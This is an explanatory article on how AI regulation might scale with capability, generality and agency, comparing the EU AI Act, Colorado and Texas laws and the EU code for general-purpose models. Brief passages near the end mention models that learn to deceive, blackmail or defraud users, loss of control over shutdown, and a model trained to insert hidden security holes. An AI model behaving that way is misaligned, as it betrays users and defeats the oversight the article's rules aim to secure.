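# How AI regulation should scale with capability, generality and agency

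## What AI rules can attach to, and why three properties matter

AI regulation is the set of laws and binding standards that governments apply to people and organisations that build or use artificial intelligence. AI systems vary widely. Some do one small job, such as sorting spam, while others can write software, answer medical questions and operate a computer on a user's behalf. Almost a billion people were using these more general systems by early 2026, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), to which over 100 experts contributed. A spam filter that makes a mistake loses an email, but a model that gives competent help with a biological weapon could contribute to mass deaths. Most legislators and researchers therefore favour scaled rules, under which obligations grow with the danger.

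Governments already scale rules in other fields. In *Drawing Lines*, a 2023 essay from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, Bommasani points to income tax, whose rates rise with each bracket, and to the EU's Digital Services Act, which keeps its strictest duties for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Tiers make a law more complicated because officials have to decide who belongs in each one and move the thresholds as conditions change. Much of the adjustment to US tax brackets follows a consumer price index, but nobody has settled on an equivalent for AI.

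### Trigger, duties and enforcer

A scaled rule has three parts. The trigger is the measurable fact that brings a system or a company under the rule. The duties are what the law then requires, and the enforcer is the body that checks compliance and can punish a breach.

California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, had all of them. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes the trigger as a model that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train (its "training compute") and, after an amendment, at least $100 million worth of computing. Developers of such models would have had to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", meaning certain outcomes with mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The state attorney general would have enforced the bill and could have sued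 for damages.

A rule's trigger and its duties can vary separately, so a person may object to a bill's trigger but accept its duties. The same trigger could bring a light duty, such as regular disclosure, or something close to the regime for nuclear power stations, with operating licences and continuous inspection. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe that whole range without favouring any point on it. A legislature could also treat a single very large training run as the sign that a developer needs supervision, and then impose duties that extend well beyond the model, such as vetting staff or protecting trade secrets.

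Some duties can also be imposed sooner than others. Toner and Fist, drawing on a series of expert workshops in 2023, thought the US government could begin with a register of advanced models but should wait to require danger tests until there was an agreed set of them. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) notes that California and New York have since passed laws requiring incident reports and published risk assessments. Publishing an assessment is a weaker duty than being safe enough, and according to *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), no US law requires developers to make their safety practices adequate to the risk.

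Bommasani sorts the possible triggers for AI rules into four groups: who built the model, what resources went into it, how it performs in tests, and what effect it has once people use it. A trigger should match the concern behind the rule, and officials must be able to measure it. These requirements often conflict. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but the figure is weak evidence of who will get hurt. Actual impact is much closer to what the public cares about, but it can be observed only after release.

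### From model to deployer

An AI model is the network produced by training. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn an input into an output. Its developer (EU law says "provider") gathers data, runs a first round of training that lasts weeks or months, and then refines the result. Few people can do much with the weights alone, so someone builds a system around them, adding an interface, content filters, web access and other tools. GPT-5 is a model and ChatGPT is a system. The deployer is whoever puts the system to use, and the deployment context is the setting and purpose of that use.

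Other companies may come between a model's developer and the business that uses it. Suppose a developer trains a general model without hiring in mind. A second firm trains it further on CVs, and a third builds the result into a recruitment product connected to a database of applicants. A retailer then buys the product and uses it to decide who gets an interview. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) calls the firms in the middle adapters and integrators.

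A legislature can attach a rule at any point on this chain. It could make cloud companies identify customers who buy very large amounts of computing, or make the developer test the model before release. It could require the integrator to keep logs and limit which tools the product can reach, or require the retailer to tell applicants about the software and have a person review rejections. The EU's AI Act imposes strict duties on systems for listed purposes that it calls high-risk, including hiring. The UK government preferred to apply rules only at the end of the chain, where AI is used. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes its 2022 position that the state should regulate the use of AI, not the technology itself. Rules can also attach to the developer as a company, regardless of which model it is training.

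Each point where a rule can attach has a weakness. The developer can change the model itself but cannot foresee most of its uses, and courts have generally been reluctant to blame the makers of general tools for what customers do with them. Wang and colleagues give the example of telephone makers, who are not held responsible for crimes that people plan by phone. The deployer knows the use but usually cannot find a fault that training put into the weights. Rules about models can also miss the products built on them. Sexton observes that model-level rules do not cover OpenAI Codex, Claude Cowork and OpenClaw because they are agent systems, not frontier models.

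Roles can also shift. Under the AI Act, a deployer takes on the legal duties of a provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. This keeps somebody responsible, but it does not settle who caused what. Wang and colleagues argue that once a firm has trained a model further, nobody can cleanly determine which company's work produced a given behaviour, and a court would have to reconstruct the history at some expense.

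Koonin (2026), of the Hoover Institution, thinks that people who call for comprehensive AI regulation conflate the use of AI within a country with the worldwide development of ever more capable systems. He considers rules for domestic use broadly feasible but thinks any government can do much less about development.

### Capability, generality, agency and autonomy

Capability is how well a system performs tasks, including dangerous ones. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the world champion at Go, was highly capable at that game but could do nothing else. It chose its own moves, but they affected nothing outside the game.

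Lawmakers concerned about capability are usually thinking of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Sexton listed seven in May 2026, from five American companies, Mistral in France and DeepSeek in China. Toner and Fist point out that people also use "frontier" for any model above a fixed level of danger. A model that fits both definitions will stop fitting the first once newer models overtake it, but it will still fit the second because it remains as dangerous as it was.

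Generality is the range of tasks a system can do, including tasks it wasn't specifically trained for. The original ChatGPT of 2022, running on GPT-3.5, could translate, give advice and write code, though it did much of this unreliably and acted only in response to a person's message. Generality comes in degrees, and experts classify the same family of systems differently. Toner and Fist use AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as an example of a narrow model, while Bengio and colleagues count its successor, AlphaFold 3, as general-purpose because researchers can adapt it to several biological problems.

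Agency is a system's capacity to pursue a goal through many steps, using tools and changing its plan when something goes wrong. An early self-driving car on a test track that plans a route and replans around obstacles has a good deal of agency, even if it drives badly, can only drive, and needs an engineer to approve every manoeuvre.

Autonomy is how far a deployed system may act without human approval. A spam filter has a lot of autonomy because it diverts thousands of messages without anyone approving each one, but it makes no plans and has only one modest skill. An AI agent, in the usual sense, combines agency with at least some autonomy, acting toward a goal with limited human oversight.

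The difference between agency and autonomy matters for law because someone chooses how much autonomy a system has. A programmer can make a coding agent ask before each command or let the same model run all night. Feng, McDonald and Zhang, in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), grade autonomy by the role left to the user. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) adds that human approval does not make an irreversible action, such as permanently deleting a file, reversible. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that most evaluations of autonomy still rely on tests of capability.

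*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) scores four systems from 0 to 5 on scales close to these three properties. Its "goal complexity" scale is close to agency, and its "efficacy" scale measures how much a system can change its surroundings. It has no separate scale for capability, and its autonomy scale combines what a system can do alone with what its operators allow.

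| System | Autonomy | Goal complexity | Efficacy | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Waymo driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The systems are old by the standards of late 2026, but the pattern is still useful. No system ranks first on every scale. The Waymo car has the highest autonomy and efficacy but is less general than a chatbot that cannot move anything, so a law triggered only by generality would put the chatbot in a higher tier than the car. The scores also apply to a particular set-up. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stress that new tools or a new deployment can change an agent's profile even if its underlying model stays the same.

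### How each property could raise expected harm

Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. For a system with many uses, one can multiply the two for each use and add up the results:

expected harm = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₙsₙ

Here p is the probability that a use ends in harm over some period, s is how bad that harm would be, and n is the number of uses. If a use can go wrong more than once, the expected number of harmful failures replaces p.

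A hypothetical example shows how the properties affect expected harm. A firm has an AI system issue 1,000 database commands a year. One in 100 is wrong, a human reviewer catches nine in ten of the errors, and each missed error costs $10,000. On average, the reviewer misses one error a year, so the expected annual harm is $10,000. If the firm gives the system more autonomy by removing the reviewer, the expected annual harm rises to $100,000.

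Now the firm buys a more capable system that can restructure entire databases. It makes a fifth as many mistakes, but each one costs $200,000, so the expected harm without a reviewer is $400,000 a year. The added capability has reduced the probability of a mistake but increased its severity by a larger factor. If the model is also general enough to do 50 kinds of work with similar figures, the total expected harm reaches $20 million a year.

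Capability affects deliberate misuse as well as accidents. The skill that lets a system write working software also helps it write malware, and in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Generality leads to uses the developer never considered. Agency lengthens the chain of actions. If each of 50 steps carries an independent 1% chance of an uncorrected mistake, the chance of at least one is roughly 40%. With more autonomy, fewer people can notice a mistake in time, which is why Bengio and colleagues see heightened risk from the failures of AI agents.

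This sum is a way of reasoning, not a measured law. Nobody has reliable values of p for the gravest harms, and the properties are only loosely linked to the terms of the sum. A more capable system may be safer on balance if its mistakes become rare enough. If a human reviewer approves everything out of boredom, a problem that *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists as unsolved, removing that person reduces safety very little. Severity depends heavily on the deployment context, so the same medical model is far more dangerous when it controls an infusion pump than when it suggests a diagnosis to a doctor. An average also doesn't show whether harms happen together. If 50 kinds of work depend on one model, a single flaw can hit all of them in the same week, which may be much worse for a country than the same losses spread over years. The sum leaves out benefits, which generality multiplies too.

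### Where the strongest duties should fall

Four positions dominate the debate.

- **Frontier models.** Ritchie and colleagues want a flexible regulator to oversee the most advanced AI development.
- **Highly autonomous systems.** Kasirzadeh and Gabriel hold that the strength of oversight should match an agent's independence.
- **Risky uses.** Wang and colleagues would generally regulate the applications and consequences of AI, not its technical make-up.
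- **Large developers.** Ball and Ramakrishnan would have the characteristics of the company, such as its annual spending on AI research, bring it under the law; this is entity-based regulation.

The camps overlap slightly. Ball and Ramakrishnan allow some rules about models and uses, and Wang and colleagues accept technical triggers, but only for severe risks that are impractical to address with other rules.

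## Rules that depend on where a system is used

A use-based rule applies according to what task a system is meant for and whom it affects, regardless of how much computing went into the model or how it scored in tests. A program that ranks job applicants with a simple formula learned from old hiring records is therefore subject to the same requirements as one built on a frontier model. The most elaborate law of this kind is the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, although it also has separate rules for general-purpose models.

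### From purpose to duty in the EU AI Act

Article 5 of the Act bans some practices outright. For example, a company may not manipulate people with subliminal techniques in ways likely to cause them significant harm, or use AI to infer its employees' emotions at work except for medical or safety reasons. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added a ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without consent. This ban covers providers who intend such output and those who could have foreseen it but fitted no adequate safeguards. A deployer breaks it only by using a system to generate such material.

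Most of the use-based duties fall on high-risk systems, and Article 6 sets out two ways a system can qualify. The first is through product safety law. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of the EU laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and that law requires a third party to assess the product. Software that stops an infusion pump when it detects an overdose would be a safety component. The Digital Omnibus narrowed the term. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), software that only assists the user or improves performance will not automatically count if its failure would not endanger anyone.

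The other way is through Annex III, which lists sensitive uses under eight headings: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The employment heading includes systems intended to place targeted job adverts, filter applications and evaluate candidates.

Whether the rules apply depends largely on a system's intended purpose, which is the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. Officials can read these before the product goes on sale, without laboratory tests. But the provider writes them, so a company might try to escape the rules by describing a hiring tool vaguely. Draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026 would treat a multi-purpose system as high-risk unless its documents consistently exclude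 high-risk uses.

A system on the Annex III list can avoid the high-risk label under Article 6(3) if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, looks for departures from past patterns of decisions, or does preparatory work for a human assessment. A system that profiles people, for instance by predicting how well they will do a job, can never qualify. A provider that relies on this exemption must write down why it applies before selling the system, and must register the system in an EU database.

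Having a human in the loop does not by itself exempt a system from the high-risk rules, according to *European Commission publishes long-awaited guidelines on high-risk AI systems*, law firm Hogan Lovells' summary of the 167-page draft. A tool that checks an applicant's professional licence against an official register may be exempt, but one that recommends a candidate is not, even if a manager makes the final choice. A provider also cannot avoid the rules by splitting a product into harmless-looking parts, because the Commission would assess parts that jointly influence a decision as one system.

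Consider again the retailer that buys a recruitment product to decide who gets an interview. The product filters and ranks applicants, so Annex III covers it, and it profiles them, so Article 6(3) offers no way out. Its provider must do the following:

- manage risks throughout the product's life;
- check the training data for suitability and bias;
- write technical documentation and build in automatic logs;
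- give the retailer usable instructions;
- design the product so that a person can oversee and override it;
- achieve appropriate accuracy and cybersecurity.

The provider must also assess the product against these requirements before selling it. The retailer has lighter duties. It must follow the instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight, keep the logs and tell applicants that it is using the system.

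### Later dates after the Digital Omnibus

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The original Act would have imposed them on Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 and on AI in regulated products a year later. The Digital Omnibus moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Its recitals attribute the delay to the late arrival of technical standards, national authorities and assessment bodies, which made compliance more burdensome than legislators had expected.

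Mayer Brown reports that a system already in service when the duties begin will come under them only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A company could therefore launch a hiring tool in November 2027 and avoid the duties for as long as it makes no significant design changes. Unlike these duties, the ban on generating intimate images without consent was not postponed, and providers had to comply by 2 December 2026.

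Because of the delay, nobody yet knows how well the EU's high-risk tier works in practice. Arguments about it are based on legal texts, draft guidance and forecasts.

The Omnibus also gave older product laws a larger role in regulating AI. AI in machinery will come under the EU's machinery rules, and the Commission has until 2 August 2028 to write AI requirements into them. The Act already had a similar arrangement for cars, aircraft and trains. For other products, such as medical devices, the Commission may now limit particular AI Act duties where an existing law protects people equally well.

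### Sector regulators and automated-decision laws

The British government began with sector law. In a 2023 white paper, it asked regulators to apply five principles, including safety, fairness and accountability, within their existing powers, and it proposed no new AI regulator. The financial regulator would deal with a system that sets loan terms, and the medicines regulator would deal with one that reads medical scans.

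This spares companies a second rulebook, but it gives them no list like Annex III to check themselves against. It also works less well for uses that no single regulator covers. For hiring in Britain, the equality regulator enforces discrimination law and a different body enforces data protection law. The Labour government elected in 2024 said it would legislate for developers of the most powerful models as well, but by the summer of 2025 it had not introduced a bill.

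Some older US federal laws already apply to AI according to how it is used. Tech Policy Press' *The US Must Prioritize Use Case AI Regulation* gives the example of HIPAA, the 1996 health privacy law, which governs how hospitals' AI tools handle patient data.

Colorado was the first state to pass a comprehensive AI law, in 2024, but it replaced that law with a narrower one in 2026. The 2024 act would have required companies to take steps to prevent algorithmic discrimination by high-risk systems, starting on 30 June 2026. In April a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027,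 unless a legal challenge by Elon Musk's company x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

The replacement covers technology that processes personal data and "materially influences" a consequential decision. Such decisions concern a person's education, job, home, loan, insurance, health care or essential public services. The technology's output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision and must affect the outcome. The duties then follow the decision:

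1. The developer tells the deployer what the system is for, what kinds of data trained it and where it should not be used.
2. The deployer gives people notice, before the decision, that it uses such a system.
3. If the outcome goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain the decision and the system's part in it.
4. That person may correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

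The human reviewer must have the power to overrule the system and may not simply default to its output. The EU Act requires a provider to work on the quality of a hiring tool before anyone uses it, while Colorado's law mostly gives the rejected applicant information and a review of the decision. Existing discrimination law still applies in Colorado, and fault in a discrimination case is divided between developer and deployer according to how much each was to blame.

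### The case for regulating use

The same model can draft birthday messages and screen prospective tenants, but a mistake in screening can deny someone a home. A rule that depends only on the model treats both uses alike. Newsom (2024) made this objection in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, which rejected California's bill on large models. He complained that the bill's requirements did not depend on whether a system worked in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. The bill would have applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" as long as a large system performed them.

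Newsom also raised an objection that gives less support to use-based rules. He thought smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the expensive ones, so a law that covered only the expensive ones could give the public a false sense of security. This objection is to measuring danger by size, and a good test of capability would also address it. Newsom did not reject rules for developers. He wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and a year later he signed a law that requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks.

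Another argument for regulating applications is that the developer of a general model, like a telephone maker, cannot control what customers do with the product. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted by Willison (2024), thought that if the law made developers liable for what customers did, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams could build such models. He wanted legislators to regulate applications in areas such as health care, criminal justice and critical infrastructure.

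The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has made the same argument. It invests in technology start-ups, so it has a stake in keeping rules on AI developers light. The firm published *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (Perault, 2025), which argues that governments regulated websites and browsers but left the internet's underlying protocols alone. Perault writes that the law punishes a person who attacks someone with a hammer but does not dictate how to make hammers. Fraud and discrimination are already illegal whatever tool the offender used, so prosecutors may need technical training more than new statutes.

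The hammer example suits Perault's argument because anyone can see what a hammer does. But governments regulate how companies develop medicines, and Ball and Ramakrishnan cite drug development as an industry in which legal requirements apply to each product. A patient can't see the danger in a badly made pill, and the manufacturer can remove it. Perault's argument is therefore strongest for AI harms that users can recognise and avoid, and weaker for faults hidden in the weights.

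Arguments for regulating AI according to where it is used seem to depend on the expertise regulators already have. A medical regulator knows how to weigh a device's failures against its benefit to patients, and a bank supervisor knows what an unlawful loan refusal looks like. Neither has to work out how dangerous a model is in general.

### A job advert under Texas HB 1709

Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that use-based rules are less burdensome, since far more companies use AI than build frontier models. Their main example is Texas House Bill 1709, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, introduced in December 2024. It would have required developers, distributors and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. Deployers would also have had to write an impact assessment every year and adopt a risk management policy.

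In their example, a small business advertises a job on social media, and the platform's software decides which users see the advert. The bill counted any decision with a material effect on access to an employment opportunity as consequential, and someone who never sees a vacancy can't apply for it. So the business would plausibly have to write an impact assessment and a risk management plan for its use of social media. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it could conceivably have to do the same if it used a language model to help write the job description.

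The bill as introduced does not support the example in that form. It exempted every small business, so the one in the example would have had no obligations under it. The bill used the federal Small Business Administration's definition, which in some industries includes firms with hundreds of employees. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention the exemption when they summarise the bill but not when they discuss the advert.

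Suppose instead that a large supermarket chain posts the advert. Its duties depend on whether the platform's software is a "substantial factor" in a consequential decision. Under the bill, a factor was substantial only if someone considered it when deciding, it was likely to alter the outcome, and it weighed more than any other factor. The bill did not specify whether the relevant decision is whom to hire or who sees the vacancy. The software fails the test for hiring, because the manager who picks a candidate never consults it, but it arguably passes for who sees the vacancy, because it makes most of that decision itself.

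Other parts of the bill were also unclear. It defined a deployer as someone who "puts into effect" a high-risk system, which might describe the platform better than the advertiser. It protected consumers, but its definition of a consumer excluded anyone acting in an employment context, so a court would have had to decide whether job applicants were protected at all. It also listed technologies that were not high-risk, including calculators, spell-checkers and some chatbots. But a technology lost this exemption if it was a substantial factor in a consequential decision, so the list exempted only what the main definition already excluded.

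The example does not work for the small firm, but the criticism it illustrates applies to larger ones. A cautious lawyer at the supermarket chain could not have ruled out that the duties applied, and each violation that a company failed to correct in time carried a fine of $50,000 to $100,000. The chain would also have had to describe the data and known limits of someone else's software, though only as far as it could reasonably find out. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect companies in this position to leave AI decisions to senior management or to avoid AI altogether. They cite the researcher Jeffrey Ding's argument that general-purpose technologies benefit from decentralised experimentation.

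HB 1709 died on 2 June 2025 without becoming law, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. Texas enacted a successor, HB 149, that month. According to AGORA's *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act (2025 Update) (HB 149)*, HB 149 sets up an AI council and a programme for testing systems, and requires some disclosure to consumers.

### What narrower drafting can fix

Colorado's 2026 law explicitly excludes job adverts, because it does not count advertising, search or content moderation as consequential decisions. It also excludes tools that a person uses solely to draft or organise information for human review of administrative work. The law names job applicants among the people it protects, whereas the Texas bill left doubt about whether they were covered.

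EU legislators included targeted job adverts in Annex III, the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. The European Commission's draft guidelines include the example of a system that places these adverts on social media, and Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High Risk AI Implications for the Workplace* concludes that such systems are likely to be high-risk. Mayer Brown explains that, under the draft guidelines, a tool for writing job descriptions could be exempt if it only writes up qualifications that a person has chosen, but would be high-risk if it generated the required qualifications itself.

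| | Texas HB 1709, as introduced | Colorado SB 26-189 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted job advert | Unclear | Excluded | Likely high-risk |
| AI-drafted job description | Unclear | Probably excluded | High-risk if the AI sets the qualifications |
| Small firms | Exempt | Covered | Covered, with some relief |
| Status in December 2026 | Dead | Due to apply from 1 January 2027 | Duties apply from 2 December 2027 |

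The EU's choice is less of a burden on the advertiser than it sounds, because most of the duties fall on the provider of the targeting system, which will often be the platform. A shop advertising one vacancy would at most be a deployer, which has fewer duties.

Colorado's exclusion could leave people unaware that they have been discriminated against. If men click more often on adverts for lorry drivers, a platform's software may learn to show the vacancy mainly to men. Qualified women would not know that they had missed it, and Colorado's new law would not require anyone to tell them. They could still sue under the state's discrimination law if they found out some other way.

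Narrower drafting can resolve the problem in the job-advert example without leaving those women unprotected. A legislature could put the duty on the platform and exempt the advertiser, because the platform can measure who sees an advert and change the software, while the advertiser has little power to do either. The drawback is a longer and more complicated statute. Colorado's law lists nine kinds of activity that are not consequential decisions, has a separate list of exempt technologies, and lets the attorney general issue further rules on what "materially influence" means.

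### Dangers that arise before use

Better definitions do not help with faults that training puts into a model's weights, where a deployer usually cannot find them. Ball and Ramakrishnan are thinking of models that learn to deceive their users. It makes little sense to put the safety duty on a user whom the system could blackmail or defraud.

Rules based on use also work poorly against deliberate misuse, because someone who wants a model's help with a biological weapon will not comply with requirements such as filing an impact assessment. Perault is right that the attack would be a crime, but prosecution afterwards is a poor remedy for mass deaths. The developer can test the model and add safeguards before release.

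Use-based laws also depend on legislators' foresight. The EU adopted its list of banned practices in 2024 and had to amend it two years later, after "nudification" apps had spread. The high-risk list in Annex III is easier to update because the Commission can change it without a new law, but someone still has to notice and describe each new use.

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that impact assessments could be reasonable when a bank uses AI to decide on loans or an insurer uses it to decide on health claims. They are more doubtful the more things a system can do, because no legislature can list every use of a general-purpose model in advance.

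## What generality adds, and how the EU regulates general-purpose models

A company that builds software to rank job applicants trains it for that task, using old applications with known outcomes, and tests it on others it held back. Wang and colleagues explain that companies train general-purpose models without any such task. A language model learns to fill in missing words across a huge body of text, and what it learns also lets it translate, write software, draft contracts and rank job applicants, though its developer may never have thought about hiring. Most of the strict duties in the EU's AI Act depend on the purpose that a provider states for its system, so the Act needs a way to handle products that have no particular purpose.

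### When a product has no single purpose

The law works badly if it is read to cover either only a system's stated purposes or every possible use. If only stated purposes count, a chatbot provider that states none avoids the high-risk rules, even if thousands of managers use the chatbot to sift CVs. If every possible use counts, the same provider owes the full set of high-risk duties for hiring, for credit scoring and for border control. According to DLA Piper (2026), organisations regularly ask whether tools such as Microsoft Copilot are automatically high-risk because users can put them to any purpose.

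The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, take a middle course. Officials would read a provider's instructions, contracts, terms of service, advertising and technical documents together. If these present the system as suitable for almost anything and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system would count as high-risk, particularly where its abilities make such uses feasible and foreseeable. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not prevent this if the provider's examples or marketing promote the use it forbids.

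Suppose a firm sells an office assistant that reads documents and drafts replies. Its terms of service prohibit using it for recruitment, but a video on the firm's website shows a manager asking it to pick the five best CVs. Under the draft, the assistant would be high-risk. If the firm took down the video and repeated the prohibition in its manuals, contracts and sales material, the assistant would probably not be classed as high-risk.

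The Commission proposes to treat a provider's silence as intention, and to infer what a provider intended partly from what it could have foreseen. However, the Act has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for uses outside the purpose that a provider specifies. A provider could dispute the Commission's approach in court, since the guidelines are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

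The draft is also less demanding than it first appears. *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high risk AI systems*, a commentary by the law firm William Fry, warns makers of workplace assistants that contractual exclusions without "coherent operational substance" will not protect them. But the Commission's paragraph on general-purpose systems covers how a provider describes and promotes its product, and does not require the product to refuse when someone uploads a stack of CVs. A careful provider could therefore stay out of the high-risk tier by describing its product consistently, without changing what the product can do.

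The burden may then fall on the customer. A retailer that turns an ordinary chatbot into a hiring system takes on a provider's duties under Article 25 of the Act, including documentation of a model it did not train. The original provider would normally have to share information and give technical access, but not if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. This exclusion can leave the retailer with duties it has no means of performing, which might push retailers towards specialised hiring products, whose makers do have to comply. It is unclear whether pasting CVs into a chatbot legally changes its purpose, and the Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

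The classification guidelines are not final. The Commission missed its original deadline of 2 February 2026, as Hogan Lovells note, and its consultation on the draft closed on 23 July. The Commission's help page for companies, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, still listed them as a draft in September. The amended Act gives the Commission until August 2027 to publish a final version, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. If it takes that long, companies will have the final text for about four months before the first high-risk duties apply in December 2027.

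### The separate rules for models

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act sorted AI systems by risk. The Council and the European Parliament later added a chapter on general-purpose models. It places duties on a model's developer regardless of how anyone uses the model. The European Parliamentary Research Service's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) describes the resulting Act as regulating AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities.

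The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that shows "significant generality", meaning that it can do many different kinds of task competently, and that other companies can build into a variety of products. The definition gives no number of tasks or test of competence. The Commission provided a rough substitute in its July 2025 guidelines, under which a model usually qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. A model that only transcribes speech does not qualify, even if its training took more operations than that.

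Since 2 August 2025, the provider of a new general-purpose model has had four basic duties:

- keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give it to the EU's AI Office on request;
- tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

Providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose systemic risk. The four duties mostly require providers to supply information, some of which firms further down the chain will need for their own compliance, and none requires a model to be safe. For example, the maker of a recruitment product would struggle to describe its known weaknesses if the model's developer had told it nothing.

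The Act places stricter duties on providers of models with systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk that comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models and can spread through the many products built on them. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can also designate models. Providers must evaluate these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce their systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering.

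The Act leaves the detail to a Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary. A provider that signs the Code's safety chapter must always assess four risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:** the model makes it easier to develop or use such weapons, or makes an attack more destructive.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
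- **Cyber offence:** the model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale, for instance on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large groups, or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

The provider must also look for other systemic risks, such as threats to public health or fundamental rights. The four risks above differ greatly from the uses that the Act lists as high-risk. If a model ranks women below equally qualified men, that bias falls under none of the four, and the Act leaves it mainly to the rules for hiring systems.

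For each risk, the provider decides in advance how much it will accept. It then tests the model, adds safeguards or holds the model back if the risk is too high, and explains its reasoning to the AI Office. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the Code also requires the provider to assign responsibility within the company for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and checking that the arrangement works. The people given these responsibilities must have enough money, staff, information and computing power.

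Each provider judges its model against limits it set itself, which is an obvious weakness. In a letter to EU leaders, three civil society groups, joined by researchers including Stuart Russell, complained that the most demanding obligations rest on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims about computing and test results (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). Following the Code also does not create a presumption that a company complies with the Act, whereas following an official EU technical standard does. As of October 2026, the Commission had not asked the standards bodies to write a standard for general-purpose models. The duties became enforceable on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026), so there is little evidence yet of how well they work.

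### The case for placing the strongest duties on the model

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) made an early version of this case. Its 24 authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, companies that the proposal would have regulated and might also have protected from smaller competitors. The paper covers highly capable general models whose abilities could pose severe risks to public safety. It argues that such models are hard to regulate because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, sometimes after release, because developers cannot reliably prevent a released model from causing harm, and because models can spread quickly through open release or theft.

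They therefore wanted governments to act before a model is released. Developers would test it for dangerous abilities, let outside experts examine it, base the terms of release on the results, and keep monitoring it afterwards. Governments would need a register of developers and the power to enforce the standards, possibly through licences.

Much of the argument for regulating the developer is that it is better placed than anyone else to find and repair faults in the model. Suppose a model has learned in training to write code with a security hole under rare conditions. A company that builds accounting software on the model sees only the code, and will notice the hole only if its tests reproduce those conditions. Its customers are even less likely to notice. The developer can study the model directly and retrain it, and the repair then reaches every product that runs on the updated version.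 Without a duty on the developer, a thousand companies might each have to look for the same hole, and most would lack the means to close it.

Having few developers to supervise also helps a regulator. The seven frontier models on Sexton's May 2026 list came from seven companies, whereas millions of companies use AI. Wang and colleagues, who oppose most rules of this kind, agree that the firms at the top of the chain should not be exempt from responsibility. These firms control the core of the system and have computing power and data that their customers depend on.

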